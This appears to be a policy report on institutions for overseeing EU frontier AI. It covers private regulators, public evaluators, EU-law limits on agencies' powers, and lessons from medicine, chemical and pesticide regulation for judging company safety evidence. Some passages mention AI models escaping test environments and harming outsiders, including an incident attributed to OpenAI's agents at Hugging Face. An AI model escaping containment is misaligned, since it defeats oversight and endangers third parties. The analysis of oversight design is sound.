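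To limit industry influence, Ball also suggests that staff of the private bodies could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry could be kept off the boards, and that the law could cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection even if it held a certificate. The protection also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball's example was a model that escapes from a test environment and harms outsiders, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face 15 months later.

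Hadfield and Clark rely more than Ball does on the government's power to measure results and withdraw licences. Companies cannot opt out of oversight in their model, whereas Ball's must offer legal protection valuable enough to attract them. A European version of Ball's model would probably need a different reward, such as a presumption that a certified company complies with the AI Act.

### Public evaluators with access to developers

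The case for public testing rests partly on a comparison with other dangerous industries. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to learn when governments do the checking themselves and when they leave it to private auditors. The regimes included those for aircraft, medical software, nuclear plant cybersecurity and company accounts.

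They divide audit work by subject and by stage. An auditor can examine how a company is run, how well it protects its systems, or the model itself. In each case, somebody has to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. Different people can do each part, so there are several answers to who should audit AI.

Their method for choosing has three steps. The first is to ask how critical an audit is. Criticality is high if the information is sensitive, checking a company's claims is expensive, the risks are uncertain, and people outside the company could suffer serious harm. Public bodies were more involved where criticality was high. In aviation they help develop the audits and collect and judge the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

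The next step is to assess efficiency, which matters more when criticality is low. Efficiency depends on who has, or could acquire, enough staff and money, the right expertise, and access to the necessary information. Private auditors may already have all of these for a routine security check. A public body may have none of them for a new kind of model test, but it can acquire them. Stein and colleagues want it to learn by auditing frontier models itself.

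The last step is to decide which audits public bodies should conduct and which they can leave to private evaluators. For frontier AI, public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those with white-box access to a model's internal workings or grey-box access to only some of them. Under public supervision, private evaluators could handle most checks of company management and security, as well as black-box tests, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. The case for public testing is stronger when there are few developers, because a public body can examine a few models closely but would need private help with hundreds. Even so, Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees.

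Stein and colleagues describe how governments have divided the work in nine cases, but they did not measure how effective the audits were, so they cannot say which division worked best. They assume, based on earlier research on governance, that a regime works well when its auditors' strengths match the conditions of the industry.

Hungary wants public evaluators involved much earlier. In October 2026 its government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, as Bede (2026) reports for the Hungarian news site 444. The experts could join while a company was still developing and testing a model. They would assess the model's risks and could, if necessary, slow or stop its development. Zoltán Tanács, the science and technology minister, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that Europe would be more effective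 acting together than country by country.

Tanács compared the plan to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside labs and let a government block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposes a general pause.

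Amodei has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Anthropic would have to admit the evaluators and accept the delays, but it could also benefit from rules that its smaller rivals found harder to meet, or from the trust that government testing might give its products. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The Hungarian government's support for similar measures is notable because it does not share Anthropic's commercial interest, though a discussion paper is not binding.

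Both plans would give evaluators a chance to spot problems before a model reaches the public or escapes from a test. The AI Office can already demand extensive access to a model, but it must decide case by case whether to use that power. Evaluators inside a lab could ask questions as the work went on and would depend less on the company's written account.

### Which proposals can work together

Public and private evaluators are the easiest to combine. Stein and colleagues recommend public testers for the most critical work and private firms for the rest. They also suggest that a public body could appoint auditors from a pool according to expertise. This would keep private specialists but end the developer's freedom to choose its own examiner, which Hadfield and Clark's market depends on.

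Either the AI Office or a new agency could run such a system. The Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and it could place a team like Hungary's under the Office. If the EU later created an agency, the evaluators and their access rights could move to it along with the legal powers. A stronger Office could therefore be a step towards an agency, although a Commission that had invested heavily in the Office might be even less willing to give it up.

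Two institutions could also divide a case between them. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French think tank, has proposed that the Commission keep investigating large mergers while an independent authority decides them. Similarly, the AI Office could test models and build cases while an independent body decided on fines. Zenner and Koomen believe the merger proposal would need a treaty change, so this would be a difficult compromise.

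Other combinations would be awkward. The Commission and an independent agency cannot both make the final decision on the same case. Ball wants the government commission to license private bodies and investigate misconduct, but without broad powers to make rules. Hungary and Amodei want a public authority that can stop a training run. A country could adopt both, with certificates for ordinary oversight and an emergency power for extreme cases. But developers would then gain less from the certificate, and the government would need its own evaluators to know when to intervene.

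### The questions that divide them

The proposals differ most basically in how much power an oversight body should have and who should hold it. Supporters of an agency want it to investigate and punish companies without the Commission's approval, which would require EU law to allow a larger transfer of power than a stronger Office would. Ball's private bodies could withdraw a developer's legal protection, and Hadfield and Clark's could also penalise violations, but both would need a government licence to operate. A power to stop training would go further than all of these because it would apply before a company had a product to sell.

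The proposals also differ on who produces the evidence about a model and who checks it. Under Ball's plan, the government examines a private body that in turn examines the developer, so public officials might never test the model. Stein and colleagues want officials to test models themselves whenever the stakes are high enough. Creating an agency would not settle this, since its staff could either test models or read the developers' own reports.

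Ball expects specialised private bodies to know more about developers than a government regulator could, while Stein and colleagues think public bodies can acquire the necessary expertise by doing the work. Both kinds of body would have to recruit from a field in which the developers employ many of the leading specialists.

The proposals also differ on who pays. Hadfield and Clark's regulators would get their income from the companies they oversee. Stein and colleagues prefer a mix of public money and industry fees for both public testers and outside auditors. The AI Office draws on the EU budget, so it takes no money from developers but must compete with everything else that budget funds.

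People also disagree about whose influence to fear. Zenner and Koomen worry most about foreign governments and member states putting pressure on the Commission, although they note that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. Hadfield and Clark worry about industry writing its own standards, and Ball worries about politicians expanding a regulator's mission. Evaluators who worked inside a lab every day could be influenced more subtly, by coming to like the lab's staff.

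The proposals differ in how soon oversight could begin and how it would keep pace with developers. The AI Office already exists, while Zenner and Koomen's agency would have to wait for the next EU budget. Private regulators might update their tests faster than officials could, and evaluators inside a lab could begin before a model was finished. Amodei's waiting period would instead slow developers down to give the people checking their models more time.

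## How much power EU law lets an agency hold

A separate EU agency could lawfully investigate frontier AI developers, test their models and fine them for breaches that legislation defines in detail. It probably could not order a model off the market just because its experts judged the model too dangerous. The EU treaties divide power among a few institutions, including the Commission, and since 1958 the Court of Justice has limited how much of that power they may delegate. The limits matter most to people who want an agency because they distrust the Commission, since they need the agency to make final decisions.

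### A dispute about scrap metal

In the 1950s European steelmakers were short of scrap metal and had to import some at higher prices. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, spread the cost by making companies that used scrap pay into a fund, which compensated the importers. It let two private-law bodies in Brussels run the scheme and set the contribution rate. In October 1956 the High Authority ordered two Italian steel companies, both called Meroni, to pay what they owed, and they challenged the orders in court.

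Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, shows from the case file that the dispute was originally about unfair treatment. The companies could not see how their bills were calculated. They also complained that an association founded by large Italian steelmakers collected the data for Italy. That complaint resembles what critics now call regulatory capture.

The Court annulled both payment orders. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and publish certain data, and it could not avoid those duties by delegating the work. The Court also set a general limit, now known as the Meroni doctrine. An institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", which judges can check against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that its holder is in effect making economic policy. Delegating that much would transfer responsibility to a body the Treaty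 had not chosen. The High Authority had kept the right to refuse to approve the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court did not think this was enough.

In the Romano judgment of 1981, the Court added that an administrative commission without a basis in the Treaty could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Together, the two judgments seemed to limit agencies to giving advice and making routine decisions.

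Few people paid attention to Meroni until the 1990s, when the EU began creating more agencies. According to Patrin, the Commission then relied on a strict reading of the judgment to limit agencies' powers and protect its own executive role. The Commission therefore has an institutional interest in any legal argument against an AI agency, though that does not make the argument wrong.

Agencies have meanwhile gained a lot of informal power. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, points out that ESMA and its sister authorities draft technical standards that the Commission formally adopts but has little freedom to rewrite. The aviation industry treats EASA's certification specifications as binding, although they are not law. An AI agency that could only publish testing methods might acquire similar influence, especially if developers had to explain publicly why they had not followed them. Such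 informal power is harder to challenge in court, although since 2021 the Court of Justice has been willing to review an agency's guidelines when a national court asks it to.

### What the Court allowed ESMA to do

The Court relaxed the Meroni doctrine in 2014, in a case about short selling. A short seller sells shares it does not own, hoping to buy them back more cheaply after the price falls. During the financial crisis, governments worried that this could turn a fall in prices into a collapse. A 2012 EU regulation therefore let ESMA impose binding restrictions or bans on short selling across the EU in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul this power, arguing that it gave ESMA very wide political discretion.

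The Court rejected the challenge because the regulation limited when and how ESMA could act. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (2014), lists the conditions. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that had cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had done nothing or had failed to deal with it. It had to consider whether its measure would work and whether the harm to the market would be disproportionate. It also had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify the national authorities concerned and review the measure at intervals, so a ban could only be temporary. The Commission could adopt further rules specifying what counted as a threat.

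According to the legal note *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), the Court distinguished ESMA from the bodies in Meroni, which were private companies. EU legislation had created ESMA, and companies could challenge its acts in the EU courts. The Court also found that Romano was no obstacle, since the current treaties expressly allow agencies to adopt acts of general application.

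In the same judgment, the Court accepted Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the usual basis for single-market law, as a basis for giving ESMA these powers, including the power to address decisions to individual firms. The AI Act rests mainly on the same article, so the EU could probably create an AI agency with some binding powers without changing the treaties.

The judgment is a less certain guide to broader powers. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) notes that the Court had to stress how narrow ESMA's power was to uphold it. Two of the chambers' barristers had represented the United Kingdom, but the conditions in the judgment support this reading. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticises the judgment as too brief and says the Court did not fully engage with the arguments of its Advocate General, the adviser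 who proposes a ruling before the judges decide. The Court did not explain how far an agency's discretion could extend if a law contained only some of the conditions that limit ESMA's power.

### Who answers for a decision

Ten years later the Court looked more closely at shared decisions. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it decided to sell Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, to Banco Santander for one euro. According to Simoncini, the Commission approved the sale less than an hour later. Investors who lost money argued that the SRB had really made the decision and the Commission had rubber-stamped it.

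The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, let investors sue the SRB directly. In June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling in *Commission v SRB*. It held that the SRB's plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it, so investors had to sue the Commission instead. They could still challenge the SRB's reasoning in that suit, because the Commission had adopted that reasoning as its own.

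The Court also explained that an agency may not decide the fundamental issues of a policy area alone, which involve reconciling aims that sometimes conflict. Rescuing or winding up a bank affects financial stability, public budgets and the rights of shareholders and creditors. The law therefore gives the Commission 24 hours to endorse the SRB's plan or object to its discretionary parts. If the Commission objects, the SRB has eight hours to change the plan in line with the Commission's reasons. The Commission has more control over the SRB than the High Authority had over the scrap-metal fund, because it can influence the content of a decision as well as block it.

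Simoncini thinks the two modern judgments imply different models of accountability. In the ESMA case, an agency could act alone because the law set strict conditions. In the SRB case, strict conditions also applied, but the Commission still had to share the decision. It is hard to predict which model the Court would apply to a new agency.

A judgment of December 2025 slightly narrowed the uncertainty. The SRB had decided not to rescue ABLV, a failing Latvian bank, and the bank argued that the SRB had no power to make that decision. The Court disagreed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026). To refuse a rescue, the SRB only had to find that the legal conditions were not met, whereas a rescue would also have required it to choose among policy tools. The refusal ended the procedure without imposing concrete measures or committing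 money, so the SRB could adopt it without the Commission.

An AI law that followed this distinction closely might let an agency close an investigation alone but require the Commission's signature to act against a model. A developer could then prevent its model's withdrawal by persuading either body, while members of the public who wanted it withdrawn would have to persuade both.

### Four ways to divide the power

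The arrangement for medicines, in which EMA advises and the Commission decides, carries the least legal risk. EMA's experts can greatly influence the result because the Commission does not repeat their work, but legal responsibility stays with the Commission, which is an EU institution.

EASA has more formal power, since it issues and revokes aircraft certificates itself. This fits the Meroni doctrine fairly well because EASA applies detailed technical requirements to a particular design and does not decide how much risk Europe should accept from flying. EASA cannot fine a certificate holder that breaks the rules and has to ask the Commission to do so.

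ESMA can fine credit rating agencies without asking the Commission. The legislation lists the infringements, sets a range for each fine and specifies how to adjust it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances. ESMA still has to judge whether a firm broke a rule, but legislators have already made much of the policy. The AI Act is far less specific. It sets a maximum fine and some general factors for the Commission to consider, and many of the underlying duties are broad. An AI agency that imposed fines would probably need a new schedule of infringements, which legislators would have to keep up to date.

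The ECB has the strongest legal position. Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Council, acting unanimously, to give it specific tasks in banking supervision. The ECB is also an EU institution, so the usual limits on delegating powers to agencies do not restrict it in the same way. No treaty article provides for an AI supervisor. Adding one would require every member state to agree to it and then ratify it, which could take years.

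### Withdrawing a frontier model

Suppose testers find that a model already on sale substantially helps people trying to make biological weapons, and that users can easily remove its safeguards. Thousands of European companies rely on the model. The developer offers to add a filter, but the testers doubt it will work. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the filter or withdraw the model.

| | AI Office | Agency that advises | Agency that decides |
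|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | The AI Office | The agency | The agency |
| Who signs the withdrawal | A commissioner, for the Commission | A commissioner, for the Commission | The agency's director or board |
| Who can overrule the testers | The Commission | The Commission | The agency's own leadership, or a board of appeal if the law creates one |
| Whom the developer sues | The Commission | The Commission | The agency |
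| Which court reviews the decision | General Court, then Court of Justice on points of law | General Court, then Court of Justice on points of law | The same courts, usually after the board of appeal |

Under current law, the Commission would use its Article 93 powers on the AI Office's advice. The Parliament and the Council could not cancel the withdrawal, although they could amend the Act. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues worry in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024) that the Office's advice to the Commission is opaque, which could make appeals less effective. If the Commission accepted the filter against its testers' advice, outsiders might never find out.

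An advisory agency would change this, though the Commission would still sign the decision. The agency could publish an opinion recommending withdrawal, and the Commission would have to accept the advice or explain why it had not. The developer could not sue over the opinion, because it would not be binding, but could challenge the agency's evidence in a case against the Commission. The legislation could also give a committee of member states a vote on the Commission's draft decision, as EU law does for medicines, but that would give companies and foreign governments another body to pressure.

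An agency with the power to decide could order the withdrawal itself. The Commission could challenge the order in court but could not simply reverse it. The legal difficulty is in choosing between the filter and the withdrawal. If the law only told the agency to remove models that posed an unacceptable risk, its staff would have to weigh public safety against the disruption to companies and the model's benefits. This looks very much like reconciling conflicting aims, which the Court reserves for the EU institutions.

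Legislators could reduce the difficulty by copying the conditions in the short-selling regulation. They could allow a suspension only if a model crossed a specified danger threshold without the required safeguards, or if its developer refused access to testers. The agency would have to show that milder measures had failed, consult the Scientific Panel, and renew the suspension regularly or let it lapse. A temporary order of this kind would have a good chance of surviving in court, much better than that of a permanent withdrawal based on a general judgment of risk.

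Such conditions would be hard to write for frontier AI, because a threshold that is sensible this year could be useless next year. The Commission could update the thresholds, just as the short-selling regulation allowed it to specify what counted as a threat. But this would again give the Commission influence over the agency, though through general rules and not in individual cases.

In all three versions the developer could go to court, but its customers might not be able to. A company challenging a decision addressed to someone else generally has to show that the decision directly affects its own legal position. In May 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a case by Russia's Sberbank over the sale of a Croatian bank that it owned through an Austrian subsidiary. It held that the sale had affected Sberbank's finances but not its own legal rights (*Judgment of the Court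 (Seventh Chamber)*, 2025). A European company that had built its product on a withdrawn model could face the same obstacle.

Going to court does not automatically suspend a decision, so the model would stay off the market unless judges ordered otherwise. By the time the courts gave a final ruling, the model would probably be obsolete. This makes it especially important who signs the decision.

### Independence and political accountability

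The case for having an independent agency sign decisions rests on the tariff threats that Zenner and Koomen describe. An agency whose only duty was to enforce the AI Act could ignore those threats, and could also resist European governments that wanted to protect a national AI company.

Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that somebody ought to consider economic consequences such as tariffs. Withdrawing a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses and provoke a trade dispute that puts people out of work. The Parliament approves the Commission and can dismiss it, whereas voters have almost no influence over an agency's director. The Court also supports this view in its reasoning, because it treats the balance between institutions as a protection for the companies and people subject to their decisions.

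But this accountability is weak in individual cases. The Parliament can dismiss only the whole Commission, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and is very unlikely to do so over one AI model. Advocates of an agency can also argue that elected politicians made the important choice when they adopted the AI Act. On this view, a commissioner who drops a justified case to avoid a tariff is changing the law without a vote.

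Simoncini would let agencies exercise discretion once legislators have set the priorities and made the policy choices. She also wants the Court to stop distinguishing between technical and political decisions, because complex technical assessments often involve value judgments. This is a persuasive description of AI testing, where deciding that a filter is good enough means deciding how much risk other people should bear. But the same point can support keeping the decision with commissioners, since people may reasonably want someone they can vote out, however indirectly, to make such important value judgments.

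Independence would not remove the pressure either. The Commission and the member states could probably still influence the agency through its budget and board, and the risk of foreign retaliation would give them a reason to do so.

Novelli and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which a Commission department works with one or more agencies at arm's length. The SRB is a workable model for doing this in AI. An agency would adopt and publish a reasoned withdrawal decision, and the Commission would have a few days to endorse it or object in writing. The Commission would remain answerable in court, so the arrangement would probably satisfy Meroni without a treaty change. It could also be fast, as the sale of Banco Popular showed.

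The investors' complaint about rubber-stamping would apply here too. The General Court had allowed the Commission to endorse the SRB's plan largely by referring to the SRB's reasons. Simoncini cites the legal scholar Brito Bastos, who objected that this does not show whether the Commission exercised its own judgment. For frontier AI, the danger that officials quietly delay a case is probably greater than the danger that they defer too much to the testers. A commissioner could still block a withdrawal for trade reasons and give a different explanation, but outsiders could compare that explanation with the agency's findings.

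## Judging safety evidence that companies produce: medicines, chemicals and food

Most of the evidence for withdrawing a frontier model will probably come from the developer's own tests, whoever makes the decision. European regulators of medicines, chemicals and pesticides are used to this. The company pays for the studies, picks the laboratory and writes up the results, and officials then judge whether the product is safe.

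Agencies can reach credible verdicts on companies' safety evidence if they can refuse the product, know which tests the company ran and can check how it ran them. EMA gets fairly good evidence because nobody can sell a new medicine before the authorities approve it. ECHA lets companies sell chemicals once they have filed their data, and has found gaps in many of the files it later checked. EFSA could not tell which studies companies had withheld until a dispute over a weedkiller persuaded legislators to make companies announce their studies in advance.

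### How EMA examines a medicine

A company often contacts EMA years before it applies for approval. It can ask for scientific advice on its trials, including which patients to recruit, what to compare the drug with and which result would count as success. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had taken regulatory advice on 23 of the 26 cancer drugs studied. The advice sets the standard before anyone knows the results, so a company cannot easily redefine success afterwards. But it also gives EMA a stake in a trial it helped to design. In 2019 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, suggested that EMA should as far as possible use different people to give the advice and to assess the drug later.

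After the trials, the company submits a dossier on how it makes the drug and the results of tests in the laboratory, in animals and in patients. EMA's committee for human medicines appoints two of its members to lead the assessment. They come from national authorities, and each has a team of assessors. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the two teams prepare their reports independently. EUPATI's guide for patients, *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*, explains that peer reviewers then check the reasoning in both reports, and the other committee members add comments and questions.

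The committee sends the company a list of questions, and EMA pauses its timetable until the company replies. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the committee sends a second list. According to EMA's *Introduction to the assessment of medicines in the European Union*, the committee can also consult outside specialists, call the company in to explain itself, or ask for inspections of trial sites, laboratories and factories. Inspectors at a trial site can compare patients' original records with the company's report and may find an invented patient or a side effect left out of the report, which neither assessment team could have spotted from the dossier.

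The committee tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot, according to EMA's *How the committees work*. Its opinion then goes to the Commission. Once the drug is on sale, a separate safety committee monitors reports of side effects, since even a large trial may include too few people to reveal rare ones.

EMA does not repeat the company's trials. Two teams reading the same dossier are likely to catch mistakes in the company's reasoning, but much less likely to notice data the company left out. EMA has also traditionally relied on companies' own statistical analyses. It did not start a pilot in which its assessors analyse the raw data on individual patients until 2022, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long done this routinely.

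### Why the power to refuse produces evidence

Companies answer EMA's questions because they cannot sell a drug until they do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because companies then have the most reason to comply. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA is much less able to act. The institute also credits the FDA with creating knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

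The clearest European evidence comes from medicines for children. Since 2007, EU law has required companies to test new medicines in children unless EMA grants a waiver. However, a company may postpone these trials until after the drug's first approval, which is often for adults only. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* (Hwang, Tomasi and Bourgeois, 2018) followed 326 trials in children for 122 medicines that the EU approved between 2010 and 2014. By November 2017, companies had completed 86% of the trials planned to finish before approval, but only 23% of those planned to finish afterwards. The gap remained large after the researchers adjusted for the type of study, the kind of disease and the date of the plan.

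This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the power to refuse. Trials planned for later had less time to finish before the researchers stopped counting, and companies may have postponed the hardest ones. But companies asked for and received extensions for half of the trials, typically of about two years, even though they had a legal duty to do the trials and a valuable reward for completing them, usually six more months of patent protection. They had completed every required trial for only 21 of the 122 medicines.

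EMA also uses its power to refuse approval. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher‐Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020) compared decisions on 21 uses of cancer drugs for which EMA or the FDA had accepted incomplete evidence. For four of the uses that the FDA approved, either EMA refused approval or the company withdrew its application because it expected a refusal.

The AI Office has no comparable moment of leverage, because a developer can release a model without the Office's approval. Any test the Office asks for after release is like a children's trial planned for after approval. The Commission can fine a developer for not cooperating, but the AI Now Institute warns that rich technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. A threat to withdraw the model is more serious, but becomes less believable as more businesses depend on the model.

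### When the evidence comes later

EMA sometimes recommends a drug on incomplete evidence if the drug treats a serious disease and the company agrees to do more studies. The resulting conditional authorisation lasts a year and is renewable. The EU had granted 89 of these by the end of 2023, almost half in the previous four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. This approach looks attractive for AI because it would let a developer release a model while testing continued.

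Companies often deliver the promised evidence late. Salcher‐Konrad and colleagues checked on the cancer drugs in their study after a median of just over seven years. By then, 61% of the obligations that EMA had attached to conditional approvals had run late, compared with 40% of the FDA's equivalent obligations.

EMA's own figures are more favourable. PharmTech's *Conditional Marketing Authorization Has Positive Impact in Europe* reports that EMA reviewed the 30 conditional approvals from the scheme's first ten years and found that about 70% of the obligations had needed no extension. EMA's review covered all diseases, which may explain part of the difference. The authorities did not suspend or revoke any conditional approvals in those ten years. This may be because every drug deserved to stay on sale, or because the authorities found it too hard to take a drug away from seriously ill patients.

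More recent data show that the uncertainty can last for years. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues looked at the 26 cancer drugs that received conditional approval between 2017 and 2022. By the end of March 2025, ten had gained full approval, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. The median time to a final outcome was about four and a half years. Companies were not always to blame, since ten of the 14 drugs still waiting had not yet reached their last deadline because EMA had allowed several years from the start.

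The original evidence was often weak, too. Of the 28 main studies behind these approvals, 26 had no comparison group. Only three of the 18 drugs scored on a standard scale for cancer treatments offered a substantial benefit.

If a company misses its deadlines, EMA can write to it, summon it, order an inspection or start a procedure to restrict or revoke the approval. A quieter option is to recommend against the annual renewal, which is how belantamab mafodotin, one of the two withdrawn cancer drugs, left the market. Regular renewal helps the regulator because the company has to keep justifying the product.

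A conditional release for AI models could copy the renewal but would need much shorter deadlines, because hardly anyone would still be using the model after four and a half years. The Office might give a developer two or three months to finish the remaining tests, and permission would lapse automatically if the developer missed the deadline. This would need new legislation.

### Chemicals: sell first, check later

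REACH, the EU's chemicals law, has a stricter-sounding rule, "no data, no market", for the substances that companies must register. But at registration ECHA mostly checks that the file is complete. In 2025 the agency received 13,978 new and updated dossiers and issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its staff looked at 31% of the dossiers by hand during this check. A company gets a positive decision once it has supplied the required information and paid the fee, whether or not anyone at ECHA has judged the studies to be good.

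ECHA examines the quality of a sample of the dossiers in a separate compliance check. The law originally required it to check at least 5% of them. By 2019 companies had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers, and about a third of those ECHA had checked did not meet the requirements, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019).

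Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) gives a worse figure for 2016, when ECHA opened 183 new checks and asked for missing information 168 times, or in about 91% of cases. However, ECHA prioritises dossiers it suspects have gaps, so neither figure shows how common poor dossiers are overall. The chemical industry's own review suggests they are common. Companies in a voluntary scheme re-examined 2,514 dossiers in 2024 and had updated, or planned to update, about 73% of them, according to *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report* (Warmington, 2025). Some of those updates will have added new knowledge, so the original dossiers were not necessarily at fault.

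The European Commission responded by raising the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must check for compliance from 5% to 20%. Its *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) gave ECHA until the end of 2023 to reach this target for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year, and until the end of 2027 for smaller volumes. ECHA announced in February 2024 that it had checked more than 20% of full registrations. Because many companies register the same substance, the Commission expected the new targets to cover about 30% of all registered substances, which would still leave most substances without a compliance check.

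ECHA can order a company to supply missing data, but the company can normally keep selling the substance in the meantime. If the company does not respond, ECHA has to pass the case to the national authorities, which handle enforcement.

ECHA also rarely checks the laboratories behind the data. In 2025 it asked for 12 audits of laboratory studies, 11 chosen at random and one because of a specific concern. That is very few compared with almost 14,000 dossiers, but random selection means that no laboratory can be sure it will avoid an audit.

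Dossiers also go out of date. The Food Packaging Forum cites a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for updating their registrations and 18% had broken their duty to update them. ECHA was still reporting late updates and poor data in mid-2026, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), though the same review found that dossier quality had improved.

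The AI Office's position is closer to ECHA's than to EMA's because it receives developers' own reports and chooses which to examine. ECHA's record suggests that when companies must file documents but the regulator checks them only occasionally, they will file many documents, and many of those will be weak. But the Office oversees so few developers that it could check every safety report if it had enough qualified staff.

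### The glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. In 2017 ECHA's experts also decided against classifying it as a carcinogen.

IARC and EFSA had different jobs and used different evidence. IARC considers whether a substance could cause cancer under any circumstances. It used only publicly available research and looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself, and its evidence included unpublished animal studies that manufacturers had paid for.

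A regulator that ignores company studies loses the evidence from some large, standardised experiments, but one that relies on them asks the public to trust results that outsiders cannot read. After EFSA published its conclusion, 96 scientists wrote to the Commission to criticise how the agency had weighed the evidence. Critics also objected to some EFSA experts' ties to industry.

EFSA had started its glyphosate assessment from a draft by a German authority, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. Researchers working for members of the European Parliament later found that the institute had copied long passages from the companies' application. The institute replied that this was normal practice when assessors agreed with the text, but readers still could not tell which judgments the officials had reached themselves. When glyphosate next came up for renewal, the EU had four countries prepare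 the draft together.

More than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative that called for a ban on glyphosate and asked the EU to base pesticide approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The Commission rejected both demands in December 2017 and renewed glyphosate's approval for five years. It argued that companies should pay to prove their products safe, but promised to make their studies more transparent. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to withhold glyphosate studies from people who had asked for them.

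### Registering studies before they start

The Parliament and the Council adopted the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, in June 2019, and it has applied since March 2021. Companies still pay for the studies and choose the laboratories. But a company that commissions any study to support an application must now notify EFSA before the study begins. EU laboratories must notify EFSA too, so the agency has two records to compare.

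When the application arrives, EFSA checks it against its list of announced studies. If the company has no good reason for including an unannounced study or leaving out an announced one, EFSA treats the application as invalid, and the company faces a six-month delay after correcting the problem. The rule is meant to stop companies from commissioning several studies and submitting only the most favourable. The penalty is well designed because the delay costs the company sales without requiring EFSA to prove bad intentions or impose a fine.

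EFSA also has to publish the studies, apart from confidential details, early in its assessment and invite comments, so that outside scientists can point to other evidence before EFSA reaches a conclusion. If there is serious controversy or the results conflict, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study, paid for by the EU budget, to verify the company's evidence. This meets part of the citizens' demand, but only in exceptional cases and only if the Commission asks.

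Glyphosate remained contested after the new rules took effect, and the Commission approved it for another ten years in November 2023. The manufacturers had submitted their dossier in 2020, before the rules applied, so that decision provides little evidence of whether the reform works.

### Using the same methods for frontier AI

Advance registration would suit AI evaluations in one respect, because a developer can run a test many times with different prompts and tools, then report the version that makes its model look safest. To prevent this, the developer could tell the AI Office beforehand which tests it would rely on, how much time and help the testers would have, and which result would make it delay the release. Any outside testing company would notify the Office separately, as laboratories notify EFSA.

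Notices of every test would overwhelm the Office. A pesticide study can take two years, whereas an AI developer may run thousands of automated tests on unfinished versions of a model. Developers could more practically register only the tests that support the safety case and keep an automatic log of the rest for inspectors. The Office would also have to keep some notices secret, because a detailed plan for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon could be useful to someone trying to build one.

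A developer could still change its plans after registering them, sometimes for good reasons. Companies changed 62% of the children's trials that Hwang and colleagues studied, not counting changes to the completion date. When they changed the number of participants, they usually reduced it. The Office would therefore need to see each change to an important test, with the reason for it, before the developer knew the result.

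Two independent assessment teams would be fairly easy to arrange. The AI Office could form one, and experts from national authorities or the Scientific Panel could form the other. Each would write its report before seeing the other's. If they disagreed, the Commission would learn that the evidence could be read in more than one way, which a single agreed report can hide. Two teams would strain the Office's small evaluation unit, so it might have to reserve this method for the most capable models.

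The two teams should also start from different evidence, since the weakness of EMA's version is that both read the same company report. One team could start from the developer's evidence and the other from its own tests of the model.

To check the test process, inspectors could confirm that the developer tested the same version it released and gave the testers as much time as it claimed. They could also read a random sample of the model's full responses, including any the developer had excluded as errors. In medicine, inspectors have detailed standards of good practice for trials and laboratories, but AI inspectors would have much less guidance and would often have to use their own judgment.

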